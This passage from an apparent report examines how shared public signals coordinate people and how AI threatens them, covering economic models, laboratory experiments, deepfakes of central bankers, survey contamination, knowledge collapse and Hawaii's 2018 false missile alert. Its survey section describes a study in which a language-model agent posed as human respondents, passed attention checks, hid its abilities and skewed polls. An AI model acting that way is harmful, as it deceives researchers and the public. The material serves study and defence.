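The harm is much greater if people don't know the signal has deteriorated. Suppose they think its precision is still 1 when it has fallen to 0.1. They keep giving it a weight of 0.83, and their average squared error rises to about 7.0. If they had known, they would have given it a weight of 0.33, and the error would have been about 1.6. A forgery that comes through a respected channel would have this effect, because people would give it the same weight as the channel's genuine messages.

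Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the 2002 paper's model mostly supports central banks revealing more, although many readers had taken it as an argument for revealing less. A small improvement in the public signal makes people worse off only if a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is positive only when r is between 0.5 and 1, and it peaks at 1/8 when r is 0.75. A small improvement can therefore do harm only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as one person's private information. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on gathering and analysing data than any private forecaster, and cited evidence that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones.

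Svensson also compared having a public signal with having none. The signal helps whenever its precision is above b(2r − 1). This threshold is always below b, the precision of people's private information, so a public signal at least that precise is always better than none.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply, but pointed out that the threshold b(2r − 1) can be high when people care a great deal about matching each other. With r at 0.95, for example, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise as the private one. They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are unrelated. If most people believe something false, the official figure and private estimates may share that error. In one of their examples, a central bank may do better by publishing a less precise figure that doesn't share the public's error.

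A central bank watches markets for clues about the economy. One argument is that the better the bank is at shaping the market's beliefs, the more market prices reflect only the bank's own views.

Svensson's objection is convincing for a well-run central bank but weaker for a signal that someone has corrupted, because it depends on the official source being fairly accurate and on people knowing how accurate it is.

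Real people also seem to overreact less than the formula implies. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, draw on their earlier experiment, in which paired participants tried to choose numbers close to both an unknown value and each other's choice. Participants gave the shared signal more weight as matching became more important, but significantly less than the theory predicts. Most behaved as if they understood that their partner had seen the shared signal, but overlooked that their partner would be making the same allowance for them. If the shared and private signals are equally precise and r = 0.8, this reasoning gives the shared signal a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.83, and the hospitals would clear 42 beds too many.

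Cornand and Heinemann find that if everyone reasons this way, a more accurate public signal always helps in Morris and Shin's original model. That model assumes that matching other people's choices has no value to society, and that people who guess the crowd's choice well gain only at the expense of those who guess badly. This may be true of speculators, but in an evacuation everyone benefits if the buses and the police arrive together. Cornand and Heinemann also review later models in which matching is valuable to society. Public information is more valuable in such cases, though people can still follow a false signal too closely.

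### When each person sees something slightly different

If people lose a shared signal, they have to rely on their own readings of the situation, which will differ slightly. Game theorists study this with global games, models of coordination in which each player gets their own noisy reading of the true situation. Morris and Shin (2000) explain these models in *Global Games* with an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme.

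Two firms are deciding whether to invest in a district. If both invest, each gains v, the value of the project. A firm that invests alone gets v − 1, and a firm that stays out gets 0. If v is above 1, investing is profitable whatever the other firm does. If v is below 0, investing is never profitable. If v is between 0 and 1, a firm should invest only if it expects the other to. When it is common knowledge that v is 0.4, they might both invest or both stay out.

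Now suppose that each firm sees its own slightly inaccurate estimate of v. A firm with an estimate below 0 stays out. A firm with an estimate of exactly 0 thinks there is an even chance that the other firm has a lower estimate and will stay out, so it expects to lose at least 0.5 by investing. A firm with an estimate just above 0 faces nearly the same odds and also stays out. That gives firms with slightly higher estimates a reason to stay out, and the same reasoning repeats for estimates up to 0.5. Firms with estimates of 1 or more are confident enough to invest, and similar reasoning leads firms with lower estimates to invest, down to 0.5. In the only remaining equilibrium, each firm invests if its estimate is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below.

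This holds no matter how small the errors are. If v is 0.4 and the estimates are usually accurate to within 0.01, both firms can be almost certain that investing together would be profitable, but neither invests. A credible public announcement that v is 0.4 would make joint investment possible, though not guaranteed.

Losing the announcement would not always be harmful, though. If v is 0.6, the private estimates lead both firms to invest, whereas with a public announcement each might stay out because it expects the other to. The same is true of depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank. A public signal can help people escape a bad outcome, but it can also give them a common reason to panic.

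Global games also help explain why markets can react strongly when a central bank states the obvious. Morris and Shin point out that traders learn from the statement what other traders have just heard, much as the students did from the remark about the late instructor.

### More information and more reliable information

Chris Edmond found that consulting more sources to make up for a weak public signal can backfire if someone is manipulating those sources. His working paper *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2011), which preceded a 2013 journal article, models citizens who would each join an uprising if the regime were weak enough for it to succeed. The regime knows its own strength and can spend resources to appear stronger than it is.

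Citizens learn about the regime from media outlets. Each outlet gives some weight to the truth and the rest to the regime's preferred story, and each citizen reads every outlet with some random error. For example, if the regime's true strength is 30 but it pretends to be at 50, and the outlets give the truth a weight of 0.4, their reports will centre on 42.

Suppose for simplicity that citizens join if their overall impression is below 40. With one outlet and a typical reading error of 10 points, about 42% of citizens join. With 25 such outlets, the random errors largely cancel out and impressions cluster more closely around the doctored figure of 42, so only about 16% join. With 100 outlets, about 2% do.

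Citizens in the full model know that regimes exaggerate and adjust for it, but they can't adjust by the right amount because regimes of different strengths exaggerate to different degrees. They also can't pool everything they have seen. If every regime exaggerated equally, or if citizens could coordinate perfectly, propaganda would fail. Edmond finds that otherwise, once there is enough information of this kind, a regime survives whenever survival is possible.

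More reliable outlets have the opposite effect. If the outlets in the example gave the truth a weight of 0.9, their reports would centre on 32, and most citizens would join. In the model, greater reliability hurts the regime exactly when more information helps it, and a given percentage change in reliability has twice the effect of the same percentage change in the quantity of information.

Edmond uses this to compare early mass media with social media. Radio and mass newspapers gave people more information under the totalitarian regimes of the early twentieth century, but the regimes controlled much of it, and Nazi Germany heavily subsidised radio sets. Social media also gave people more information, but from more scattered sources that were harder for a regime to control. In his model, if the quantity and reliability of information rise by about the same percentage, the regime becomes more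 likely to fall. Edmond was writing during the Arab uprisings of 2011, and he assumed that social media in that period was more reliable. A technology that multiplied reports while making them less reliable would resemble early radio as he describes it.

The model is about citizens trying to overthrow a government, but other groups that need to act together could face the same difficulty. For example, residents who check twenty local websites for flood news gain little if all twenty repeat one doctored report.

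### Public signals in the laboratory

Experiments give some idea of how readily people follow a public signal and what makes them less likely to follow it. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) set up small markets that could settle at either a high or a low price. Before each trading period, they tossed a coin in public to decide whether to announce "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". Economists call a signal that has no bearing on the underlying facts a sunspot.

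When traders submitted sealed bids, the market price always followed the announcement. It followed only occasionally when traders could see each other's bids and offers, since they could then respond to what others were doing and try to move the price in the direction they wanted. When the announcement instead forecast "sunshine" or "rain", traders in the sealed-bid market did not coordinate on it, which fits the failure of the @ and # signs in Hong Kong.

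*The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) reports an experiment that varied how many people shared a signal. It is a working paper, and its 2019 journal version has the same main findings. In the experiment, 288 students in Berlin played 80 rounds in changing pairs. Both members of a pair chose a number from 0 to 100, and earned more the closer their numbers were. A pair could match on any number, but 50 was the safest choice for someone who had no idea what the partner would pick.

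Most participants also saw a random signal of 0 or 100, which had no effect on payoffs. The researchers counted a pair as coordinated if its numbers differed by no more than one.

| Signal | Chance that both partners saw the same number | Average distance of choices from 50 | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8 | 92% |
| Private, loosely related | 62.5% | Near 0 after early rounds | 85% |
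| Private, closely related | 90.5% | 17.3 | 65% |
| Public | 100% | 46.7 | 83% |

With no signal, every group soon settled on 50. With a public signal, every group came to follow it, although nobody had trained them to and the signal was meaningless. The 83% includes the early rounds, when they were still learning. The public signal gave them no advantage, because 50 was already an obvious number to coordinate on. The result mainly shows how strongly people respond to a number when they know everyone else can see it.

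The group with closely related private signals did worst, coordinating less often than people who had seen no signal. Partners saw the same number about nine times in ten, which was often enough to tempt some of them to follow it but too seldom for them to rely on it. Following the signal was a mistake, but it cost them little. If both partners followed their own signals, each could expect 1.81 euros in a round that counted for payment. The best possible response to such a partner would earn 1.83 euros, and few people would work out a better strategy for two cents.

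In another version, each participant saw a public signal and a private one. In theory they should have ignored the private signal, because their partner couldn't see it, but many did not. The average distance of choices from 50 was 31.6, down from 46.7 with the public signal alone. It was 26.1 when the two signals disagreed and 35.2 when they agreed. Some groups still followed the public signal, but others never settled on a common strategy. A public message can therefore become less effective at coordinating people when each also receives a private message on the same subject, even if the public message has not changed.

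### From small games to societies

In all these laboratory games, the participants knew the payoffs, and the organisers told them truthfully how the signals worked. The random announcements contained no claim that could be false, so these experiments did not test how trust falls after repeated errors. They support the claims that people readily follow public signals and that competing private signals interfere. The sudden stop after the seventh false alert is a calculated result. Evidence for it would have to come from real alerts or from experiments in which the signal can be wrong.

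Coordination can be much more fragile among many parties than between two. Suppose an agency in the alert example has 0.9 trust in the alert and needs several other agencies to act, and it gives each of them an independent 0.95 probability of doing so. If it needs five others, the chance of success is about 0.70, and it should act. If it needs ten, the chance is 0.54, and it should wait, even though it trusts the alert and each of its partners more than in the two-agency case. If any eight of the ten are enough, the chance rises to about 0.89, so spare capacity can make up for a lot of doubt.

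Real organisations also differ in what they stand to lose, which can turn a sudden stop into a gradual decline. An agency that would lose only 5 from a failed response, instead of 15, needs a one-in-three chance of success to take part. An agency that would lose 30 needs a three-in-four chance, so it would drop out at the fourth false alert. The response shrinks by one agency if the others can manage without it; otherwise, everyone stops when the most cautious agency does.

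Long acquaintance helps real institutions coordinate. A town's police and bus company are more like the fixed partners in Hong Kong than the strangers, and may have practised together or agreed in advance who moves first. But the fixed partners could take turns because they faced the same choice 60 times. In an emergency new to both institutions, the bus company can't rely on routine to know which road the police will open, so it will need a signal that both trust.

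## How can AI damage shared signals?

Outside the laboratory, people may try to fake, drown out or discredit a shared signal, and AI makes all three easier. AI can also weaken shared signals when nobody intends harm, by changing what people hear from each other and what they bother to learn.

### Forging a trusted source

A forger needs recordings of the person they want to imitate, and hours of a central bank governor's speeches are public. AI software can turn these recordings into a fake video or audio clip, which the forger spreads through an advertisement or fake profile. People who recognise the governor take the message as seriously as a real one, and many may act on this false signal before the governor can deny it.

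Scammers used deepfakes of central bankers in many countries in 2026. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Scam Targets Greek Central Bank Governor* (2026) describes fake videos from February that showed the Bank of Greece's governor, Yannis Stournaras, promoting an investment platform with high returns. In April, the Banque de France (2026) warned of deepfakes that impersonated its leaders and sent people to fraudulent websites. Cyber Daily's *Bank of England warns of AI deepfake scams featuring Nigel Farage* (2026) reported that images on X in June showed the politician Nigel Farage kicking the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, in a television studio. The posts linked to an article promoting a financial scheme.

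Some of these forgeries follow a common script. In a statement published in Euro2day's *False articles with deepfake images of Yannis Stournaras*, the Bank of Greece described an invented clash between its governor and a well-known journalist, and said fraudsters were using the same scene in other euro-area countries. AI lets them reuse a scene that works by substituting each country's governor.

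Most of the forgeries were used for fraud. A swindler needs each victim to believe the message, but does not need the victim to think that anyone else has seen it. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a case in which a fake version of Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call and helped to take US$3.8 million from one man. An attack on a shared signal, such as a forged announcement that a bank was about to fail, would have to persuade many depositors at once, and persuade each that the others were convinced, while reporters and the central bank itself were looking at the same clip.

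A possible exception comes from Colombia, where Banco de la República (2026) denied in April that its governor had given an interview circulating on social media and described such posts as meant to misinform. Forgeries can also disrupt a service without deceiving the general public, as when a faked picture of a damaged railway bridge stopped trains in England in 2025.

Even crude frauds may weaken genuine messages. The Central Bank of Malta's *Warning* (2026) advised people to disregard and not share deepfake videos of several governors, including its own. That is sensible advice, but someone who learns to ignore every video of the governor will also ignore a real one during a bank run. The bank reduced this risk by reminding people that its genuine statements appear on its website and official social media accounts, where people can check.

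Taking the forgeries down is harder. *Bailey demands crackdown on 'downright criminal' social media fraud* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the Bank of England found it "very hard" to trace and remove the advertisements that used Bailey's image. In October, Bailey complained that platforms have no real liability for what people post on them, whereas newspapers are legally responsible for what they print.

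### Flooding the channels

Someone can use AI to flood a channel with thousands of messages, none of which has to be convincing, as a forgery does. This can succeed because writing a claim with AI takes seconds, while checking it may take a person an hour.

Suppose an emergency control room can check 50 reports from the public each day. During a storm it receives 40, of which 30 are true, so it can check them all. A fire crew that set out before a report was checked would be right 75% of the time. Then someone adds 360 machine-written false reports. The control room can now check only one report in eight, so it confirms about four of the 30 true ones. The chance that an unchecked report is true falls to 7.5%. The bus company and the police in the earlier example needed at least a 60% chance of success, so they would have acted on unchecked reports before the false ones were added, but not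 afterwards.

Flooding can cause either failure. Crews will mostly act on false reports if they keep responding without checking, or ignore the 30 true ones if they stop responding. They seem more likely to stop when the fakes are numerous and poorly made, since people soon learn that most reports are worthless.

Evidence that this happens on a large scale is thin. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. That shows how quickly publishers have adopted AI, but an article written by AI can still be accurate. The control-room example also leaves out the defender's use of AI. Software that could sort 400 reports as quickly as other software wrote them would remove much of the attacker's advantage. Flooding also works only on open channels, so an attacker could not bury a siren under 360 others without access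 to the system that sounds them.

### Denying genuine evidence

Fakes can be useful even to people who never make one. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is plausible because people know that fakes exist. A minister whose real remarks leak can claim that the recording is AI-generated. Her supporters have a reason to believe her, and others may decide they can't tell whether it's real, so people doubt a true signal.

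Easy denials also hurt people who are telling the truth. Suppose that 80 of 100 damaging recordings are genuine and 20 are fake, and that all 20 victims of fakes deny them. If only 10 of the people in genuine recordings dare to deny theirs, two thirds of denials are honest. If all 80 do, only a fifth are honest, and an official who is the victim of a forgery will struggle to convince anyone. Researchers have tested how often such denials work, mostly in experiments about politicians' scandals.

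### Splitting the audience

People can lose a shared signal even if everything they hear is true. Before a flood, one resident asks her AI assistant what to do and learns that her street is safe and that she should stay off the roads. Her neighbour, who uses a wheelchair, gets advice to leave by noon. A bus driver learns which roads will close during his shift. Each answer may be more useful than a general announcement. But the residents don't know what the driver has heard, he doesn't know how many of them plan to leave, and none of them can point to a statement that everyone received.

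When AI tailors its answers to each person, people may hesitate to act on a true signal, even if they trust it completely, because they can't tell whether others have the same information. Tailored answers that usually agree could mislead people in the same way as the closely related private signals in the Berlin experiment. Similarly, a shop that quotes each customer a personal price removes a price that everyone could see.

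According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, chatbots already rival search engines for questions that need explanation, and developers are building assistants that will remember a user's history for long periods and adapt to it. That makes fragmentation plausible, though the paper is mainly a forecast. But there is also evidence that AI makes people more alike. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote with ChatGPT produced much more similar texts. If most people ask one of a few models, the answers they get may differ less than rival newspapers' front pages.

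Similar answers would still be a weaker signal than a broadcast. Two neighbours who receive the same advice separately have mutual knowledge at best, meaning that each knows the advice but not that the other knows it. An assistant could easily fix this by quoting the official warning word for word and adding that everyone in the district has received it.

### Contaminating the inputs

AI can also make a statistic wrong before anyone publishes it. If AI programs answer a survey in place of people, a respected pollster may calculate everything correctly and still publish a false figure. Readers will trust the figure, and forensic analysis of the press release won't reveal the error.

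*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that AI programs can pass as people in online surveys. Westwood, a political scientist, built a program in which a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, played an invented person with a given age, income, education, party and home state. The program kept a memory of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. A second layer of software read the survey page, paused for a realistic time, moved the mouse and typed one key at a time, with occasional mistakes. The instructions were about 500 words long and did not say how to answer any particular question.

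Survey companies use attention checks, such as telling respondents to pick a certain answer, to catch bots and careless people. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attempts at 20 such checks. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the program hid its ability by declining 97.7% of the time. When it answered as invented people who had not finished high school, it named 30% of state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5% when it answered as people with postgraduate degrees.

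Adding a one-sentence instruction was enough to bias the program's answers towards either party. Asked about the 2028 presidential election, it chose the Republican 38.3% of the time by default, 97.3% when instructed to favour Republicans, and 1% when instructed to favour Democrats. Its stated party membership barely changed, so a pollster checking the sample's partisan balance would see nothing odd.

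A few such respondents can change which candidate leads in a close poll. If one candidate leads by one percentage point among 1,600 people, the lead is 16 people, and 17 fake supporters of the other candidate reverse it. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed who was ahead. It would have taken 55 to 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

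These calculations cover what an attacker could do once its respondents are in a poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that getting them in is a separate problem. Companies that maintain panels of regular respondents track devices, behaviour over time and suspicious patterns across accounts. Completing one survey does not show that a program could build a believable history on such a panel without being noticed. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for a poll, and that polls which contact people by random phone number or address are probably immune.

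Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of AI chatbots in real surveys. Software flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human. It flagged about 16% of another 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but even those probably came from older scripted bots. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas AI chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all of the study's measures.

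The finding that less than 1% of respondents were flagged as fake is reassuring partly because their answers looked like random clicking, which mostly cancels out. Coordinated fakes could matter even at that level, because 1% of a 1,600-person poll is 16 people, about as many as it takes to reverse a one-point lead.

Neither side has made its main tool available for outsiders to test. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, funded the field study, and its detection software is not open to other researchers, as Westwood pointed out to Retraction Watch. Rothschild and colleagues, who include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, likewise complain that Westwood has not published his code.

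People who use AI to help write their own answers are a more common problem. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific participants reported doing so on open-ended questions. In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that a model can shape the substance of such answers as well as their wording. If many people consult the same few models, the resulting errors lean in the same direction, so a larger sample won't remove them.

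Older kinds of fraud also persist. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad who filled in surveys for money and often knew little English.

Contamination first causes people to believe a false signal, because they don't know its quality has fallen. Once they find out, they may reject sound figures as well. Rothschild and colleagues already worry about damage to the reputation of survey methods that AI hardly threatens. For example, voters might dismiss every poll as the work of bots, even those conducted by knocking on randomly chosen doors.

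### How well can people and software spot fakes?

People mostly can't recognise synthetic material, which makes all of these problems worse. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy averaged 57% for video, 53% for images and 62% for audio. Those studies used fakes made in 2024 or earlier, and generators have improved since.

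Detection software does well on the kind of material its makers trained it on. Prolific's tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI programs and all 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch. Five systems produced the AI surveys, and none was Westwood's program. Because the test included only 124 human surveys, the tool could still wrongly flag about 2% of human responses, which would be enough by itself to account for every response it flagged at the 12 companies.

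Deepfake detectors do much worse on unfamiliar fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that people had circulated online during 2024. A standard accuracy score was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

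Even a good detector misses some forgeries and flags some genuine clips, and when forgeries are rare, most of the clips it flags are genuine. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine clips of officials and 10 forged ones. A detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips will flag 9 forgeries and 50 genuine clips. An editor who trusted it would publish the remaining forgery and reject 50 genuine clips. A stricter detector would catch that forgery but reject more genuine clips.

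### Learning less from each other

The problems above involve particular messages or figures. Acemoglu and colleagues model a slower one, in which good AI advice reduces the stock of shared knowledge.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what other doctors know. Other doctors get almost all the benefit of that addition, so she doesn't consider it when deciding how much effort to make. An AI system that reads the symptoms well gives her less reason to make the effort, so she adds less to this shared knowledge, which also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.

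The model measures each kind of knowledge by its precision, as in the hospital example. If X is the precision of general knowledge today, E is the effort each person makes, k is how much that effort adds to the shared stock, and S is how much the world changes between periods, then precision in the next period is

1 / (S + 1/(X + kE)).

Effort increases general knowledge, and change in the world reduces it. People decide how much effort to make by weighing it against how much it would improve their own decisions. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile. For example, learning about a patient's symptoms helps only someone who knows what they might mean. Less knowledge can therefore lead to less effort, which reduces knowledge further.

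The table shows the outcome for one invented set of numbers, starting from a well-informed society. A decision succeeds only if a person gets both the general part and the particular case right. Without effort or AI, people know their own case with a precision of 1, and each unit of effort adds 4. The other values are k = 20 and S = 0.1. Effort E lowers a person's utility by E^1.2/1.2.

| Precision that AI adds about one's own case | General part right in the long run | Own case right | Decision succeeds |
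|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 76% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 81% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 84% | 0% |

In every row, people get better at their own cases but worse at the decision as a whole. The damage would be hard to notice at first. When an AI that adds a precision of 1 arrives, people still have the general knowledge earlier generations built up, so their success rate rises from 72% to about 80%. It falls only as that knowledge goes out of date. With other numbers, moderately accurate AI can leave people permanently better off, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best level of accuracy is generally below the maximum.

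The model can also describe a fragmented audience, because it divides the population into "islands" whose members learn only from each other. Halving the size of the islands halves k. In the second row of the table, that would cut the chance of getting the general part right from 84% to about 68%, even with no increase in the AI's accuracy. Better pooling of what people learn always helps in the model, which is why MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) mentions public forums, professional networks and open repositories as protection.

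Complete collapse depends on several assumptions:

- Knowledge of one's own case is worthless without general knowledge.
- AI gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- People cut their effort sharply when it becomes less useful. In the model, knowledge can fall all the way to zero only if the power in the cost of effort is below 1.25. Above that, even a very small stock of knowledge draws out enough effort to make it grow.

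*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) concentrates on the last two. Nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI accuracy, and the original paper doesn't estimate it. Kallel and El Louadi expect the response to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers may keep learning even when a machine could answer for them, because they face legal liability and have licences and reputations to protect, while people who learn only to get a task done may stop.

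AI already creates some general knowledge, contrary to the assumption that it creates none. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They also note that AI can help a doctor turn a hard case into a published report, so that less effort produces more shared knowledge. If such contributions outweigh the effort that AI displaces, the stock of shared knowledge grows.

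Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In one extension of their model, AI generates some general knowledge by itself but can't fully replace what people contribute. Knowledge can still fall into a low state, but that state is above zero by an amount that depends on how much AI discovers. The extension therefore supports the warning about decline better than the warning about collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, raises a different objection, that the model has no overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its results on stability.

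The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study which found that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, since programmers who ask a chatbot leave no public answer for the next person. But they may be sharing what they learn somewhere less visible, such as a company's internal pages. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share those solutions.

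The model does not include coordination, since each person's success depends on knowing the facts and not on what others do. It is still relevant to shared signals because people need general knowledge to judge them. A resident who understands roughly how rivers rise can see that a forged flood forecast makes no sense, and why a genuine one deserves attention even on a sunny day. A society that lost such knowledge would be more likely to believe forged forecasts and to ignore genuine ones.

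### Which of these are happening?

AI forgeries of trusted people have been documented in many countries, mostly used to steal from individuals. Researchers who have looked for people using AI to answer surveys have found that it is common. Measurements also show a large fall in public questions on Stack Overflow. Autonomous programs that could swing a poll exist, but the one broad check of commercial surveys found almost no sign of them.

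The claims about flooding and fragmentation are supported mostly by argument. AI clearly produces a great deal of text and increasingly tailors it, but there is little direct evidence that checkers fall hopelessly behind or that people stop acting together because they can't tell what others have heard. The evidence that denial works comes more from experiments than from records of how often it succeeds in public life. Knowledge collapse is a theoretical possibility, and one of the theory's central assumptions no longer holds.

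## What happens when emergency alerts are false or doubted?

Authorities usually investigate false emergency alerts and publish their findings, so alerts provide better evidence of what people do when a shared signal fails than most other signals do. One of the most closely studied cases began with a drill and involved neither AI nor an attacker.

### Hawaii's missile alert

Shortly after 8 a.m. on Saturday, 13 January 2018, shifts were changing at the warning centre of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency. North Korea had been testing missiles, and the centre's staff had practised their checklist for an attack 26 times. The night supervisor started another drill without notice by phoning the centre and playing a recording that imitated US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira,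 2018), prepared for the state, reconstructs what happened next.

The recording began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained a line from the script for a real attack, "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal said later that he had heard only that line. His menu offered a test alert, which would have stayed inside the agency, and a live one. He chose the live one and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. At 8:07, phones across the state showed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

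His colleagues realised the mistake when their own phones went off. The times below come from Oliveira and from AP's *Tick tock of terror* (2018), which sometimes differ by about a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert reaches phones, television and radio |
| 8:08 | The state's adjutant general, Joe Logan, learns that it is false |
| 8:09 | Logan tells the governor, and the warning centre tells the counties |
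| 8:10 | Pacific Command confirms that there was no launch, and Honolulu police learn of the mistake |
| 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert, which keeps it from reaching more phones but sends nothing to those that already have it |
| 8:19 | A real missile would have landed at about this time. Hawaii News Now, a local broadcaster, tells users of its app that the alert was a mistake |
| 8:20 | The agency denies the threat on social media |
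| 8:24 | The governor shares the denial |
| 8:30 | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) agrees that the state can send a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The governor, the police and the military knew within three minutes that the alert was false, but the agency told the public nothing for 13 minutes. This was partly because the checklist had no step for telling the agency's own press officer, who contacted a colleague at 8:18 to find out what was happening.

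The correction took another 25 minutes because nobody had prepared one. Staff also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA first. One official called FEMA at 8:26 but could not get through, reached it at 8:30, and then had to log in remotely and write the message. FEMA said afterwards that the state had not needed its approval.

Between 8:20 and 8:45, two official messages contradicted each other. The false alert had sounded a loud tone on nearly every phone in the state, while the denial had gone to people who followed the agency on social media. A hotel guest who saw the denial had to decide whether to trust a post over an alert that read "This is not a drill." Even if she trusted the post, she couldn't assume that the hotel's staff had seen it.

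### What the investigators found

On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) attributed it to human error during a routine test. Federal investigators later found that the officer who sent it believed Hawaii was under attack and meant to send a live alert, as quoted in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019).

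The difference affects which remedy would have worked. Oliveira recommended that the confirmation box ask the officer whether he wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would catch someone who had clicked the wrong line of a menu, but an officer who believed that a missile was coming would have clicked "yes" to that question too.

In Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) pointed out that the officer who sent the alert was the only one on duty who thought the attack was real, so a rule requiring a colleague's approval would have prevented the alert. McGinnis was a senior official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the channels that carry US alerts. The day supervisor was not in the room, having assumed that the drill was only for the night shift.

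Oliveira also found earlier problems. The agency had replaced its alert software a month earlier and given staff only basic training on it. Its planners had noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had written one. The officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and colleagues had worried about his work for more than ten years. The agency dismissed him, and its administrator resigned. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay in correcting it.

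### What residents did

DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, asked people in Hawaii what they had done and felt in response to the alert. Most did not seek shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They looked for more information by checking news sites and social media and watching what others were doing, which disaster researchers call "social milling". This suggests a calmer response than the "widespread panic" McGinnis described to the Senate.

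Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, collected interviews that 207 people had given to news outlets. The forms of sheltering they list add up to 70 people, about a third of the sample, which is consistent with DeYoung's finding. They report that 136 people took protective action, but they counted calling or texting others and packing emergency supplies as protective action. Twenty-one people described themselves as panicked and 51 as fearful. Reporters tend to quote people with dramatic stories, so the true share who panicked may have been lower.

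The interviews also show how people judged whether the alert was real. Thirty-six said they believed it because of the tension with North Korea. Others tried to check it. Of these, 26 used social media, 11 used television, and 16 listened for the sirens, which staff had only pretended to sound. Only three called the authorities. Four people correctly decided that the alert was false because the sirens were silent, but a broken siren would have misled them during a real attack.

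Gissing and Avci estimate that about 64 people may not have tried to check the alert at all. In this case, checking did little harm and spared some people a good deal of fear. But officials expected only 12 to 15 minutes of warning for a real missile, and a family that spent five of them looking for confirmation would have lost at least a third of its time to reach shelter.

The alert also changed how some people felt about warnings. Murthy and colleagues classified 5,880 Twitter posts written before the correction and 8,650 written in the 38 minutes after it. In many of the early posts, people were trying to find out whether the threat was real. After the correction, people also began asking how they could trust the next alert. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes a study of 1.2 million posts by 14,830 people in Hawaii, which found that anxiety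 could persist after people learned they were safe. Neither study shows what people would do if another alert came.

### A faked picture of a broken bridge

Hawaii's false alert came from the state, but authorities also rely on warnings from the public, which anyone can send. In December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in northwest England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture on social media appeared to show a partly destroyed railway bridge in Lancaster. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The picture, a suspected AI fake, delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

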